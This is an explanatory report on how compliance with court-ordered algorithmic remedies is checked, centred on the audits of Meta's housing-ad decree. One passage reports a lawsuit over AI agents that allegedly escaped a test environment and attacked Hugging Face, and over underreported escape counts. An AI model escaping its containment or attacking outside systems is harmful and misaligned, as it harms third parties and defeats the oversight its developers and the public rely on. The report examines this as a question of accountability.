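# Verifying compliance with court-ordered changes to algorithms, and what it implies for AI laboratories' safety commitments

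## What is a court-ordered algorithmic remedy, and what does it take to verify one?

An algorithmic remedy is a legally binding requirement to change, restrict or delete an algorithm or a model. US courts and regulators have imposed such requirements in disputes over who sees housing advertisements, models trained on unlawfully collected data, and social media features that states blamed for harming teenagers. These remedies come after the harm. Lee (2025) points out in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* that most new law on artificial intelligence mostly has companies assess and reduce risks in advance, and offers little once something has gone wrong.

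After a court orders a change to a ranking algorithm, outsiders have difficulty checking whether the change happened. The algorithm runs on its owner's servers, gives different users different results, and can change overnight without anyone outside noticing, so the company under the order nearly always has the best evidence of whether it has complied. By contrast, when a court tells a factory to stop discharging into a river, anyone can take a water sample downstream.

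### The legal forms and what enforces them

An injunction is a court's order to do something or to stop doing it. After a trial, the judge sets the terms and doesn't need the company's consent. A company that disobeys risks being held in contempt of court, which usually means fines that mount until it complies. In US federal courts, the side alleging contempt generally has to prove the breach by clear and convincing evidence, and the order has to be clear enough that the company knew what to do. An order to "reduce bias" in an algorithm, with no number attached, would therefore be hard to enforce through contempt, as would even a very precise order if nobody outside the company could document a breach.

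Companies often settle before a trial. If the court then enters the settlement as its own order, the result is a consent decree (or consent judgment), which the National Health Law Program's *Q&A* (2019) on Justice Department policy describes as a negotiated agreement enforceable through a motion for contempt. A settlement can work as a consent decree even if its title doesn't say so. The Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) with Meta, which ended a housing-discrimination case over Facebook's ads, works as one because a federal court entered it and its text enjoins Meta. Enforcement through contempt can still be slow. Under that decree, the government must give Meta written notice and at least sixty days of talks before it goes to the judge.

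Consent decrees often also name an independent monitor, a practice that originated outside software. The City of Minneapolis' *Consent decree explained* describes its use in policing cases, where a monitoring team regularly reports to the court and to residents.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition, can issue orders of its own. According to the FTC's (2025) overview of its powers, the agency files a complaint, and a company that wants to settle signs a consent agreement without admitting liability. The public normally has thirty days to comment before the commissioners decide whether to make the order final. A company that contests the complaint goes before an administrative law judge, then the commissioners, then a federal appeals court.

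A company that violates a final FTC order can face a civil penalty for each violation, but the FTC must sue in a federal district court, which sets the amount and can add an injunction. *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2025), a federal regulation published in the eCFR, caps the penalty at $53,088 per violation. A legal article on Mondaq explains that each day of a continuing failure to obey counts as a separate offense, so a failure that lasted a year could cost up to about $19.4 million. That would ruin a small firm but is a negligible sum for the largest technology companies, though the total can be higher because a single practice can amount to many violations.

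An FTC case can end in an order from the commission itself or from a federal court. In 2019 the commissioners ordered the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica to delete algorithms. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to an order that a federal court in Pennsylvania entered in 2024, and it can be held in contempt if it violates that order.

A private settlement is a contract, and the weakest of the four forms. If the defendant breaks it, the plaintiff cannot revive the old case. vLex's legal reference entry *Consent Decree* says that the plaintiff has to file a new lawsuit and wait behind earlier cases. However, a federal court can keep the power to enforce a settlement if its dismissal order requires the parties to comply, incorporates the terms, or retains jurisdiction with the parties' agreement, according to a ruling from the Northern District of Illinois. In *Hendrickson v. United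 States*, a trial judge agreed in 2014 to enforce a settlement that the Hendricksons had reached with the government in 1985. The Second Circuit held that the judge had no power to do so, because the 1985 dismissal order had neither reserved jurisdiction nor included the terms.

A promise made in a private settlement can later become part of a court order, as happened with Meta's housing ads. Under a 2019 settlement with the National Fair Housing Alliance, a private civil-rights group, Meta limited the options that advertisers could use to target housing ads. The 2022 decree required Meta to keep those limits, which let the federal government enforce them in court.

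### What the orders require

Algorithmic remedies come in three kinds:

- Reach a measured outcome. Meta's 2022 decree made it build a system to bring the audience that sees a housing ad closer to the audience eligible to see it, and the Justice Department announced numerical targets that Meta had to meet in stages.
- Delete a model. The FTC told Cambridge Analytica to destroy the Facebook data it had deceptively collected along with "any algorithms or equations derived from" that data. Lawyers call this algorithmic disgorgement, and by early 2025 Lee counted at least nine further FTC settlements that used it.
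- Change a design or a practice. A consent judgment that a federal judge in California signed on August 26, 2026 requires Meta, among much else, to hide like counts by default, as PPC Land (2026) reported.

One order can combine them. The 2022 decree also made Meta withdraw an audience-building tool from housing ads, a change of practice with no numerical requirement.

The evidence needed to verify a remedy depends on the kind of remedy. When the remedy is a measured outcome, a reviewer can check the figure, although the parties chose that figure and may have chosen badly. Verifying deletion requires proving that no copy of the model, and nothing built from it, survives anywhere in the company. For a design change such as hiding like counts, a researcher can open a test account and see whether the counts are gone, but would struggle to tell whether the setting reaches a fifteen-year-old who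 signed up as an adult, or whether hiding the counts does teenagers any good.

### Four questions about any finding of compliance

"The company complied" can mean a great deal or almost nothing. Which it is depends on the answers to four questions.

1. What is measured? Discrimination and harm to children do not come with a gauge, so the parties pick something countable to stand in for them. The Fair Housing Act protects seven characteristics, and the targets in Meta's decree cover sex and estimated race or ethnicity. A perfect score would leave disability and religion, for instance, unexamined.
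2. Whose data does the measurement rest on? If the company gathers, filters and labels the records, its choices are already inside the result before any checker arrives.
3. Who checks, and with what access? Orders use many names for the outside reviewer, meaning any third party that checks compliance: auditor, assessor, monitor, technical committee. The name matters less than who selects and pays the reviewer, what the reviewer can demand to see, and who gets to read the findings. Jeff Allen of the nonprofit Integrity Institute told Tech Policy Press that independent verification of Meta's statements under the 2026 judgment was important, but that the states would apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. The terms of a consent decree are public. The evidence that a company kept to them may not be.
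4. What follows a failure? Under Meta's housing decree a first missed target calls for an explanation and a repair plan, and two in a row let the parties start formal dispute resolution. Violating a final FTC order can lead straight to a suit for penalties.

### Four grades of checking

The third question needs more detail, because "verified" covers at least four activities that differ enormously in what they can establish.

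The simplest form of verification is attestation, a company's formal, often sworn, statement that it has complied. A named executive signs it, and a false statement can bring legal trouble of its own, so the signature shows what the company is willing to assert at that risk. The statement may still be false, even if the executive believes it, because it is easy to be wrong about a system that hundreds of engineers work on.

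In recalculation, an outside reviewer recomputes the result from the company's data. This catches arithmetic mistakes, a misapplied formula, or a missed target that the company reported as met, but not omissions from the data. For example, Meta identifies which ads count as housing ads, so an apartment listing that its process misses is left out of the calculation. The 2022 decree addresses this by requiring Meta to sample its own classifications and report how many were wrong, but Meta also produces those error counts.

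Inspection inside the company goes further, because outsiders can read source code, query the running systems, go through logs and question engineers. They can find gaps between what the company reports and what its systems do, and they have a fair chance of learning the cause. Time, skill and scope limit them. A large company has far more code than a small team can read, and the team usually depends on employees to show it where to look. Inspectors who search every server on a list will miss a copy of a model on an unlisted server.

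Outside researchers can test a system without permission. They run a black-box test, which uses only the system's inputs and outputs, and compare the results with the company's claims. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) used this approach to study the effects of the 2022 decree in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. Perhaps the greatest advantage of outside researchers is that they can investigate questions the decree did not address. However, they work with small samples, often cannot tell why the system behaves as it does, and cannot see anything the company keeps private. The method is close to useless on its own for verifying deletion orders, because a company may still have a copy of a model that it has withdrawn from public use.

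The people with the most access to a company's systems work under terms the company helped write, while people who owe the company nothing have the least access. A court can weaken this link between access and dependence on the company, because it can compel the company to open its systems to someone it would not have chosen. An auditor the company invites voluntarily has no such power to back up requests for access.

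### Why compare court orders with AI laboratories' promises

A lab commitment is a public promise about safety by a frontier AI developer, a company that builds some of the most capable AI models. Many of these promises appear in a developer's safety framework, its published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Developers also make joint promises. On September 29, 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The signatories promised internal controls, an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to evaluate the resulting reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police'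 AI development*). President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce a moral obligation by filing a motion for contempt.

The legal footing is therefore very different, but outsiders are in much the same position. They have to trust a company's account of a system that only the company controls, whether the claim is that an ad system now treats men and women alike or that a laboratory keeps its experimental models contained. Court orders are a useful comparison because people have already had to decide what would count as proof of compliance with them.

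A pending case may bring the two together. On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over an incident in July, when the company's AI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint says that OpenAI told the public about 27 cases of agents escaping its control during tests but admitted more than 80 to state investigators. The allegation may not hold up at trial.

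OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge every major laboratory has identified, and that it has published technical and independent reports since the incident and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state also argues that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive. Any company's voluntary promises can acquire legal force this way, because a promise that misleads the public may break the law even if nobody required the company to make it. The FTC has a similar power over deceptive practices, and it has subpoenaed both Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

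California is seeking binding orders that would require OpenAI to change how it operates. If a judge grants them, someone will need a way to check whether agents in OpenAI's test environments stay where the company says they are.

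## How was compliance measured in Meta's housing-ad settlement?

The Justice Department published five reports by the firm that checked Meta's results under the 2022 decree over its housing ads. The reports show in unusual detail how such a check can work.

The case began in August 2018, when a Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) official filed an administrative complaint against Meta, then called Facebook. HUD issued a formal charge in March 2019, Meta chose to have a federal court hear it, and the two sides agreed to postpone the lawsuit while they negotiated. On June 21, 2022, the Justice Department filed its complaint and the settlement together, and a federal judge in New York entered the settlement six days later. Meta denied any wrongdoing and paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the most the Fair Housing Act allowed.

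The complaint made three allegations, according to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms* (2022). It alleged that Meta let advertisers choose their audience by race, sex and other protected traits. It also alleged that Meta offered a tool for finding users who resembled an advertiser's existing customers, using an algorithm that could take those traits into account. Finally, it alleged that Meta's delivery algorithms, which decide who within the chosen audience sees an ad, relied partly on the same traits. Meta had already restricted targeting under its 2019 settlement with fair-housing groups, and it could withdraw the tool. Delivery was harder to fix because no single setting produces the skew in who sees an ad, so Meta could not switch it off.

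The parties signed the settlement before they had agreed on numerical targets. It required Meta to spend the rest of 2022 building the Variance Reduction System (VRS), its system for balancing the audiences of housing ads, and to show the government its test results each month. If they could not agree on targets by the deadline, the settlement would lapse and the government could go back to court. They reached an agreement, and their joint letter to the judge on January 9, 2023 set out the targets and extended the settlement to June 27, 2026 (US Department of Justice, 2023).

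This arrangement gave the government more leverage during the negotiation than afterwards. The decree released Meta from the original claims on the day the VRS went live, before anyone had measured results for a reporting period. When the two sides set the targets, they also knew from the monthly meetings roughly what the system could achieve, so the targets probably reflect what Meta could deliver as much as any judgment about how much skew is acceptable.

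### How the system shifts an audience

Whenever a user scrolls to a spot where an ad can appear, Meta holds an auction among the ads whose targeting includes that user. According to Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023), the system multiplies each advertiser's bid by the predicted chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants, such as visit a website, and then adds a score for the ad's quality. The ad with the highest total wins. An apartment ad can be shown mostly to men even if the landlord never asked for men, because the system may predict that men are more likely to respond, or because shops that want female customers may outbid the landlord for women.

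The VRS works by changing the apartment ad's bid. Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), a team at Meta, explain the mechanism in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*. An impression is one showing of an ad to one user, and the system works through an ad's impressions in batches:

1. Meta delivers the first batch without any adjustment and counts how many impressions went to each group.
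2. It compares those shares with the group shares of the eligible audience.
3. During the next batch, a controller decides at each auction whether to multiply the ad's bid, which makes the ad likelier to win, or to leave the bid alone.
4. Meta counts again, and the cycle repeats until the campaign ends.

The controller receives a string of numbers summarizing the user's past behavior with ads and other content, plus the direction of the ad's current gap for each group (too many impressions or too few). It never receives the user's sex or race. Meta trained it beforehand in a simulation by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions and learns from a numerical reward. The reward is the number of new impressions that went to groups with too few, minus the number that went to groups with too many. If women have had too few and men too many, a batch that brings 60 impressions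 to women and 40 to men earns a reward of 60 − 40 = 20. Meta trained one controller for sex and another for race, and a set of rules combines them when their outputs conflict.

Meta acknowledges that the behavioral summaries probably correlate to some degree with the demographic traits. The system could hardly work otherwise, because the controller has to pick out users whose views will close the gap. Meta also built the system to reduce variance whatever its cause, including rival bids, traffic spikes and chance. The VRS therefore counteracts a skew without finding or removing its cause, and the decree requires only that the result fall within limits.

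### From audience shares to a pass mark

Measuring the result takes two shares for each group and each ad:

Eligible ratio = all ad impressions received by eligible users in the group ÷ all ad impressions received by all eligible users

Delivery ratio = this ad's impressions to the group ÷ this ad's total impressions

A user is eligible if the advertiser's targeting includes them and they have seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past thirty days. The decree weights each eligible user by the number of ads they saw in that time. Suppose an ad's targeting includes 100 women who each saw 30 ads and 100 men who each saw 20. The audience is half female, but women received 3,000 of the 5,000 impressions, so the eligible ratio for women is 60%. The weighting makes sense because people who rarely open Facebook have few chances to see an ad there.

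(Guidehouse, the consulting firm that reviewed the results, described the weight in its first report as impressions of housing ads only. That would be a worse baseline, since any past skew in housing ads would pass straight into the standard for judging new ones. The decree clearly covers all ads, so this may just be a slip in the report.)

Variance then combines the gaps for all the groups into one figure per ad:

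Variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

If an ad's eligible audience is 50% women and 50% men, but 40% of its impressions go to women and 60% to men, each share is off by 10 points. The measure is half the sum of those differences, or 10%. Halving avoids counting the same impressions twice, because the impressions missing from women's share are the extra ones in men's. Timmaraju and colleagues call the measure shuffle distance because it is the smallest fraction of impressions that would have to move between groups for the two audiences to match. The decree uses the term Earth Mover's Distance, which is equivalent here because a move between any two groups counts equally.

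Coverage is the share of housing ads whose variance is at or below a threshold. The decree uses two thresholds, 5% and 10%. Here are five invented ads:

| Ad | Women, eligible | Women, delivered | Variance | Within 5%? | Within 10%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 40% | 10% | No | Yes |
| B | 52% | 50% | 2% | Yes | Yes |
| C | 48% | 52% | 4% | Yes | Yes |
| D | 55% | 48% | 7% | No | Yes |
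| E | 50% | 34% | 16% | No | No |

Two of the five are within 5%, so coverage at that threshold is 40%. Four are within 10%, which makes coverage there 80%.

Coverage doesn't measure how badly an ad misses the threshold. Ad E would still count as one miss if women had received none of its impressions. Coverage also gives every ad equal weight, so one with 1,001 impressions counts as much as one with a million. Nor does it record the direction of each gap. Ads A, B, D and E all reached too few women, but coverage would be the same if half of them had reached too few men instead. A platform could in principle reach 100% coverage at the 10% threshold even if every ad reached slightly too few people in the same group.

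A limit set in absolute percentage points protects small groups least. For example, an eligible audience might be 60% White, 15% Black, 15% Hispanic and 10% other, while 66% of an ad's impressions go to White users and 9% to Black users, with the other two shares unchanged. The variance would be 6%, within the 10% threshold, even though Black users received 40% fewer impressions than their share of the eligible audience would imply.

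The choice of baseline is also open to question. Timmaraju and colleagues note that a baseline could come from several places, including a legal mandate or the makeup of a reference population, and that Meta chose the audience produced by the advertiser's targeting. They defend this choice on the grounds that Meta's rules already limit targeting and that the ranking algorithms don't influence it. Housing advertisers can't target by sex or age, and any area they pick must have a radius of at least 15 miles. But many American neighborhoods are segregated, so a landlord who advertises around a mostly White suburb will have a mostly White eligible audience, and the VRS will reproduce that makeup in the audience that sees the ad.

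### The targets and the results

The joint letter set eight targets for each reporting period, one for each combination of two thresholds, two characteristics (sex and estimated race or ethnicity) and two overlapping sets of ads (those with at least 300 impressions and those with more than 1,000). The targets rose twice during 2023 and then stayed at the December 2023 level for the rest of the decree. Ads with fewer than 300 impressions don't count.

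Even if a delivery system ignored sex completely, chance alone would push some ads above 5% variance. This would happen about 7% of the time for an ad shown 300 times to an evenly split audience. It would almost never happen at 1,000 impressions, which helps explain why the targets are higher for ads with more impressions.

Guidehouse published its results under the title *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification*. The table draws on four of the five public reports, those from June 2023, October 2023, March 2024 and October 2024. It covers ads with at least 300 impressions, and each cell gives the target and then the result.

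| Reporting period | Sex, within 10% | Sex, within 5% | Race, within 10% | Race, within 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 10 to April 2023 | 80.6% / 87.6% | 68.5% / 78.1% | 69.7% / 75.6% | 48.5% / 52.1% |
| May to August 2023 | 84.8% / 93.5% | 73.4% / 86.7% | 74.0% / 80.1% | 52.6% / 57.6% |
| September to December 2023 | 90.2% / 93.8% | 78.3% / 83.8% | 80.1% / 81.3% | 56.8% / 58.8% |
| May to August 2024 | 90.2% / 93.7% | 78.3% / 86.3% | 80.1% / 83.8% | 56.8% / 64.0% |

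Meta met every target in these periods. Its narrowest margin was for race in late 2023, when 81.3% of ads had a variance of 10% or less and the target was 80.1%. That 1.2-point margin is small enough that details of the measurement could have affected whether Meta met the target. Even though Meta met it, nearly one housing ad in five had a race variance above 10% in that period, and about two in five had one above 5%.

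The 2023 and 2024 figures are hard to compare because the rule for which ads counted changed. During 2023, an ad counted only if it started and finished within the same four-month period, so an apartment ad that ran from mid-April to mid-May was never counted. From 2024, Meta planned to count every ad that finished during a period, regardless of when it started.

Guidehouse's first report compares Meta's results with the targets but doesn't estimate what coverage would have been without the VRS, so it also doesn't show whether the VRS improved coverage. Meta's own researchers, Timmaraju and colleagues, ran live tests with and without the VRS and reported a significant improvement.

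### What Guidehouse did

Meta proposed Guidehouse as the reviewer and the Justice Department consented. If they had disagreed, the judge would have chosen. The decree barred anyone whom either side had already hired or consulted in this matter. Candidates also had to disclose any other work for Meta or the government in the previous five years, though such work did not disqualify them. Meta paid Guidehouse's fees. It could also mark information as confidential, which stopped Guidehouse from showing it to anyone but the government.

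Guidehouse could ask for whatever it thought necessary to check whether Meta met the targets, and a dispute over access could go to the judge. Formally, that is considerable power for a reviewer paid by the company it reviews, but Guidehouse was asked only to verify compliance with the targets, not to determine whether Meta's housing ads discriminated.

For the first period, Meta delivered its compliance report on May 30, 2023, and Guidehouse published its verification thirty days later. Guidehouse received a table with one row per housing ad. Each row held a scrambled ad identifier, the start and end dates, the impressions for each sex and each estimated racial group in the eligible and the actual audience, and the variance Meta had calculated. The table had no data on individual users, which Guidehouse wrote was not available. Guidehouse explained in later reports that, because of storage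 limits, the full eligible audience for an ad exists only briefly before Meta takes a sample from it.

Guidehouse converted the counts in this table into shares, applied the variance formula to every ad and calculated coverage. Its figures matched Meta's on all eight targets, with a difference of 0.0%. All four reports in the table above show the same result.

The perfect match is limited evidence that the figures were accurate, since two parties who apply the same formula to the same table should get the same answer. Their results would still match if Meta's software had assigned thousands of users to the wrong group before anyone built the table.

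Guidehouse knew this, so it tested the earlier stages with made-up data. It drew 6,719 ZIP codes and 10,000 surnames from the 2010 census, giving more weight to populous places and common names, and paired them to create a synthetic population. It then assigned each person a sex at random and matched them with fictional ads and random numbers of impressions. Meta and Guidehouse each ran this data through their own versions of the calculation and compared the results. Because Guidehouse knew the inputs, it could check what Meta's process did to them, which it could not do from the finished table.

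### Guessing race from a name and a place

Most of the trouble came from race. Users state their sex in their profiles, but Meta keeps no record of their race, so it estimates race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), a method from the RAND Corporation, a research institute. BISG starts from census figures on how people with a given surname describe their race, and adjusts them for where the person lives:

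P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race)

Suppose that 60% of people with some surname are White and 40% are Black, and that a ZIP code holds one in 10,000 of the country's White residents but four in 10,000 of its Black residents. Multiplying each group's surname share by its ZIP code share gives a White-to-Black ratio of 0.6 to 1.6, so someone with that name at that address has a 73% chance of being Black. Meta's cutoff is 50%, so it would count this person as Black, with no allowance for the 27% chance that they are White. If no group reaches the cutoff, Meta classes the person as "unknown" and leaves them out of the race figures.

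Guidehouse's version of BISG classified the synthetic people almost exactly as Meta's did. For instance, it counted 703 as Black, while Meta's runs averaged 686. This showed that Meta had implemented the method properly. But because the synthetic people had no actual race to check the results against, the test could not measure how often the method misclassifies real users.

Errors of that sort can make the gap between an ad's eligible and actual audiences look smaller than it is. Suppose 20% of the eligible audience is Black but only 10% of the actual audience, and BISG mislabels three in ten Black users as White in both. The measured shares are then 14% and 7%, so a 10-point gap shrinks to 7. Mislabeling can hide a gap but not create one, as long as the error rates are the same in both audiences and we set aside the people BISG can't classify.

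The cutoff also matters a great deal. Guidehouse repeated its calculation with a cutoff of 60%, the upper end of the range it considered good practice. Without privacy noise, the average variance of the synthetic ads rose from 5.0% at Meta's lower cutoff to 9.3%, and coverage at the 5% threshold fell from 54.2% to 12.9%. One probable reason is that a higher cutoff classifies fewer people, and smaller counts vary more by chance. The synthetic ads were not built to resemble real ones, so the 41-point drop can't be applied to Meta's actual results. But the choice between two reasonable cutoffs can clearly change coverage by more than a margin of 1.2 points, and in this test Meta's cutoff gave the result more favorable to Meta.

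It is also unclear who chose the 50% cutoff. In its first report, Guidehouse repeated Meta's statement that the cutoff dated from the talks with the Justice Department. In later reports, Guidehouse attributed other parts of the method to the written agreement on targets, but cited a 2021 Meta paper for the cutoff.

### Noise that Meta adds on purpose

Meta also adds random noise to the race counts, a technique called differential privacy. If published totals were exact, someone could compare them before and after one person's data went in and work out that person's estimated race. Noise blurs the difference. In the version that Timmaraju and colleagues describe, the noise can come from a bell curve centered on zero, with a spread that depends on two privacy settings, ε and δ:

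σ² = 2 ln(1.25/δ) × (Δf)² / ε²

Here Δf, the most that a single record can change a count, is 1. A smaller ε protects privacy better but makes the counts less accurate. Meta adds fresh noise to each batch of impressions, so the total noise grows as an ad runs, but more slowly than the number of impressions. After 100 batches, an ad has 100 times as many impressions as after one batch but only about ten times as much noise, so the figures for large ads are proportionally more accurate.

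Guidehouse had Meta process the same synthetic ads 30 times and compared the results with its own noise-free calculation to see how the noise affected them.

| Synthetic ads | With Meta's noise (30 runs) | Without noise |
|---|---|---|
| Average variance | 6.7% | 5.0% |
| Coverage at the 5% threshold | 32.9% | 54.2% |
| Coverage at the 10% threshold | 85.3% | 96.0% |

The measured variance of a single ad could change greatly from run to run, even though the underlying impressions were the same. One ad measured 2.9% in one run and 26.3% in another, and even the steadiest ranged from 1.6% to 6.2%. Coverage varied much less, staying between 30.1% and 35.0% at the 5% threshold, because the errors of many ads partly cancel. Guidehouse could therefore reasonably use such data to judge thousands of ads together, but a landlord or tenant would learn very little from it about whether one particular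 ad had skewed.

The noise usually makes Meta's compliance look worse than it is. Random errors can only raise the variance when the eligible and actual audiences match exactly, because it starts at zero, but they are about as likely to narrow the gap as to widen it when it is already wide. Coverage dropped so steeply at the 5% threshold because about 31% of the synthetic ads were within one point of it, close enough for a small error to move them across.

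Meta provided the evidence that the same holds for real ads. It took a sample of its housing ads, added noise, treated the result as the true data, and then added noise again 100 times. On average, the extra noise raised variance and lowered coverage. Guidehouse accepted this evidence in June 2023.

By October 2024, Guidehouse had identified two situations in which noise could help Meta. The first arises when more ads sit just above a threshold than just below it, because random errors then move more ads into compliance than out of it. Guidehouse checked the real ads and found the opposite pattern. The second arises when an ad has so few impressions that noise can push the count below zero. Meta then resets the count to zero, which can lower the measured variance. In the report's summary, Guidehouse called the reset reasonable because an ad can't have a negative number of impressions and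 the technical literature supports the practice. Those are good reasons to allow the reset, but they don't show how much coverage it added.

### The fault in the audience samples

Meta samples its users each day to measure an eligible audience. From its second report on, Guidehouse also tested whether those samples were fair, and found that their mix of sexes and races was what random selection would produce.

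Meta's samples had a less consistent effect on coverage. In the synthetic data of the October 2023 report, race coverage at the 5% threshold was 39.2% for the full audience but 43.6% with Meta's samples, an error in Meta's favor. A year later, with new synthetic data, the samples understated coverage by 0.6 percentage points.

While investigating Guidehouse's results for late 2023, Meta found that its sampling software had been returning too few users. Meta requests up to 6,000 users per sample. In the data it collected between November 24 and December 31, 2023, only 73.2% of the samples contained all the users requested, and about one in ten contained less than three quarters of them. Meta passed the 10% race target by 1.2 points in the same period.

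Guidehouse treated samples of at least 385 users as adequate, and more than 99.7% of them reached that size. The number comes from a standard formula for estimating a percentage to within 5 points, 19 times out of 20. But 5 points is also the decree's stricter limit on variance, and it seems odd to check a 5-point limit with a ruler that may be 5 points off. The ruler is better than that in practice, because most samples were far larger and an ad that runs for several days gets several of them. (At 6,000 users the error is about 1.3 points.)

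Guidehouse estimated how much the samples below 385 could have inflated coverage. Meta had no sampling records from before November 24, so Guidehouse extended the estimate from the five weeks with records to the full four months. The possible error was smaller than the margin by which Meta met each target, and Guidehouse found that Meta had complied.

Recalculation would not have exposed this fault, because the software's error occurred before Meta compiled the table. The recalculated figures matched Meta's to the decimal, as usual. Meta found the fault by investigating the results of test data that Guidehouse had asked it to run through the process.

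### Why Guidehouse still found compliance

Guidehouse set aside its concerns about noise and sampling, reasoning that both were part of the method the government had agreed to and that noise tended to worsen Meta's score. It accepted the 50% cutoff as standard practice.

It also looked at impressions missing from the figures because a user's sex or ZIP code was unknown, because too few people lived in the ZIP code, or because fewer than ten eligible or actual viewers were available on a given day. In the first period the sex and race totals differed by more than 20% for less than 1% of ads, too few to change the outcome. (That comparison finds impressions missing from one total but not the other. It can't find those missing from both.)

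These are fair reasons, given that the reviewer's task under the decree was to check whether Meta had reached the agreed numbers by the agreed method. The public record supports the conclusion that it had for the periods in the table. The record gives much weaker support to the claim that four in five housing ads reached a racially representative share of their eligible audience. That claim depends on how well BISG guesses the race of real users, on a cutoff that Guidehouse could not vary on real ads, and on counts that only Meta could produce. Outside researchers later tested the live system without Meta's data.

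### After December 2024

The Justice Department's case page for *United States v. Meta Platforms* lists five reports. Guidehouse issued the fifth in October 2024 and updated it on December 19. Five more reporting periods should have ended before the decree was due to expire on June 27, 2026. Web and news searches turned up no report on any of them, and no statement from Meta or the government about what happened to the VRS after that date.

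The reviews may have continued anyway. The decree requires Guidehouse to send its findings to Meta and the government, but doesn't require anyone to publish them. The department last updated the case page in January 2025.

The decree does not require Meta to keep running the VRS after the decree expires. In *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023), Meta said it would extend the VRS to job and credit ads in the United States, but the targets and Guidehouse's reviews never applied to those ads. Meta also had to keep the information it gave Guidehouse only until the decree expired, so the records a later investigator would need to recheck the results may no longer exist.

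## What did independent tests of Meta's ads find that the official reviews did not?

Guidehouse checked whether Meta had reached the agreed numbers by the agreed method. Outside researchers, with no more access than any paying advertiser, tested how the agreed changes affected the ads people see, first under the 2019 settlement and later under the 2022 decree. They did not accuse Meta of violating either one, but both times they found that compliance had achieved less than the announcements suggested.

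### The 2019 settlement and its audience tool

The National Fair Housing Alliance and three local groups sued Meta in March 2018 over tools that let landlords choose who would see their ads. They settled a year later in a deal that resolved five civil-rights cases. Under the National Fair Housing Alliance and Facebook's *Settlement Agreement and Release* (2019), Meta paid the groups $1.95 million and agreed to route housing ads through a separate portal with no targeting by age, sex or ZIP code. The settlement would have been void if the court had not kept the power to enforce it, so it was easier to enforce than an ordinary contract.

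Meta also changed Lookalike Audiences, the tool that finds users similar to those on an advertiser's customer list. For housing ads, the tool's algorithm could no longer consider eight profile fields: age, gender, relationship status, religious views, school, political views, ZIP code and whom the user was "interested in". It could still use most of what people did online, including the ads, apps and pages they engaged with. Meta renamed this version Special Ad Audiences and used it for job and credit ads too.

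The Alliance could check compliance by placing test ads, provided it took steps to ensure that no user saw them. Every six months Meta would report which targeting tools advertisers could use, but "not how those audience selection tools are used". Meta would also do its own study of how the modified tool affected the balance of men and women, and discuss it with the Alliance. These rights allowed the Alliance to confirm that the age menu was gone, but not to find out who saw an apartment ad, because its own test ads had no audience.

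In *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), from Northeastern University and the nonprofit Upturn, tested the tool with live ads. They made lists of 10,000 New York voters in which the share of men ranged from zero to 100%. They gave each list to the original and modified versions of the tool and showed the same generic ad to the two resulting audiences. When the list was all women, women made up 96.1% of the people who saw the original tool's ad and 91.2% of those who saw the modified tool's ad. When the list was all men, men made up over 99% and over 95%, respectively.

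The results for age were similar. Given a list of 18-to-24-year-olds, both tools produced audiences with an average age of 21.9. Online behavior correlates with sex and age, so the algorithm could find similar people without using those profile fields.

Race was harder to test because Meta doesn't report it. The researchers used voter records from North Carolina, which include race, and the estimates of reach that Meta displays before an ad runs. Suppose an audience has an estimated reach of 397,000 people, and excluding a long list of White voters lowers it to 360,000. About 37,000 of those voters must have been in the audience. If Meta can reach 81,000 people on the list in total, the audience contains about 46% of them. Repeating the calculation with a list of Black voters gives a percentage to compare with the one for White voters.

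| List given to the tool | Version of the tool | Share of Black voters in the audience | Share of White voters in the audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black voters | Original | 61.0% | 16.0% |
| Black voters | Modified | 62.3% | 12.3% |
| White voters | Original | 16.9% | 42.0% |
| White voters | Modified | 10.4% | 35.8% |

In this comparison, the modified tool was at least as skewed as the original, and more skewed in relative terms. Across twenty repeats with fresh lists, however, the modified tool was slightly less skewed. Sapiezynski and colleagues called the race results only suggestive because most people in each audience were not in the voter records.

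They also tried the tool as an employer might. They generated every combination of two to five letters in front of "@fb.com", which gave 12,356,604 addresses, and Meta matched about 11,000 of them to users, presumably its own employees. When they showed a job ad to the Special Ad audience built from that list, 88% of the people it reached were men, compared with 54% for an audience built from random phone numbers.

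The researchers wrote that Meta had implemented the tool correctly and had not violated the settlement. Civil-rights groups involved in the cases agreed, according to ProPublica's *Facebook Ads Can Still Discriminate Against Women and Older Workers*. Galen Sherwin of the American Civil Liberties Union, which had represented plaintiffs, called the findings "unfortunate but not unexpected". Meta's spokesman, Joe Osborne, replied that the company had done more than its competitors and that an advertiser determined to discriminate could do so in any medium. That is true, but the finding also applies to advertisers who don't want to discriminate.

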